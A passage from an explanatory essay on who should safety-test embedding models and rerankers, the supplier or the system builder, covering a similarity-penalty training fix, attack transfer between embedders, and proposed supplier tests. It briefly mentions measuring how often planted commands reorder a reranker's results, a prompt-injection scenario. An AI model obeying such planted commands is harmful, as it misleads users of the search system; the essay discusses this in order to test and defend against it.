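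(qᵢ · qⱼ)²

Every vector has length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. The penalty sums the squares of these similarities, so two unrelated queries with a similarity of 0.6 add 0.36, while two at right angles add nothing. This pushes the scores of unrelated texts toward zero during training. The researchers apply the same penalty to documents, and a second penalty adjusts the absolute scores for tasks that use a threshold. They expect the two together to make scores easier to interpret, though their benchmarks don't show whether a minimum score would then work as a safeguard. A builder who rents an embedder couldn't have made this change.

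Correcting a model does not correct the copies people have already downloaded, however. They keep the old version until they choose to replace it and re-embed their collection. Schechter Vera and colleagues point to research on translating vectors from one model's space into another's, which could make switching easier. But translated vectors might not keep a safety improvement, because the translation starts from the old model's vectors.

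Weaknesses in a widely used component also affect every system built on it. An attacker who studies the component can reuse the work against many of them and sometimes, as Chang and colleagues found, against other embedders. This is a good reason for suppliers to test popular models.

### What only a builder can know

A supplier rarely knows what its embedder will be used to search. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2*, a product page for a commercial model, quotes customers who use the model to search legal evidence, find film footage and store conversations for a personal wellness app. A lawyer may need the most violent photograph in a case file to come first, while the wellness app may have good reason never to show violent photographs, so a single rule inside the embedder would fail one of them. Schechter Vera and colleagues suggest other uses for their open model, including turning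 it into a reranker or a tool that chooses between language models.

The builder knows who the users are, which files they may open and how serious a mistake would be. It can also observe the whole pipeline, including combinations of components that no supplier has tested. But it may lack the skill to use that knowledge. NVIDIA tells developers to test its embedder with data from their own use case, both alone and as part of the full system, and to deal with unforeseen misuse. A bank may have a team for this work, but a housing association may have only one person, who also has other IT duties.

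Suppliers' terms kept the experts Indira Saravanan and Fraser from testing commercial generators, and may also keep builders from testing the models they rent. Terms that make builders responsible for testing should also permit it.

NVIDIA reasonably calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility", but unless the supplier and the builder agree on who does what, each may assume that the other has run the tests. The most sensible division makes the supplier responsible for how the component behaves in any system and the builder responsible for whatever depends on the particular system.

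For an embedder, the supplier could publish how often it retrieves harmful answers, along with its results on ordinary questions so that builders don't mistake poor search for safety. For a reranker that follows written instructions, the supplier could report how often planted commands change the order. Suppliers can run these tests without knowing who the customer is, and researchers have already published versions of them. If the rate of harmful retrieval were high, builders would know not to count on the embedder for protection, though the supplier wouldn't necessarily need to retrain it.

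The builder would remain responsible for setting permissions, deciding who may add documents, and using its own data to choose thresholds. It can hand some of this work to a hosted search service that enforces permissions and applies updates, but someone at the housing association still has to make sure that former employees lose access and that tenants can't see each other's repair files.
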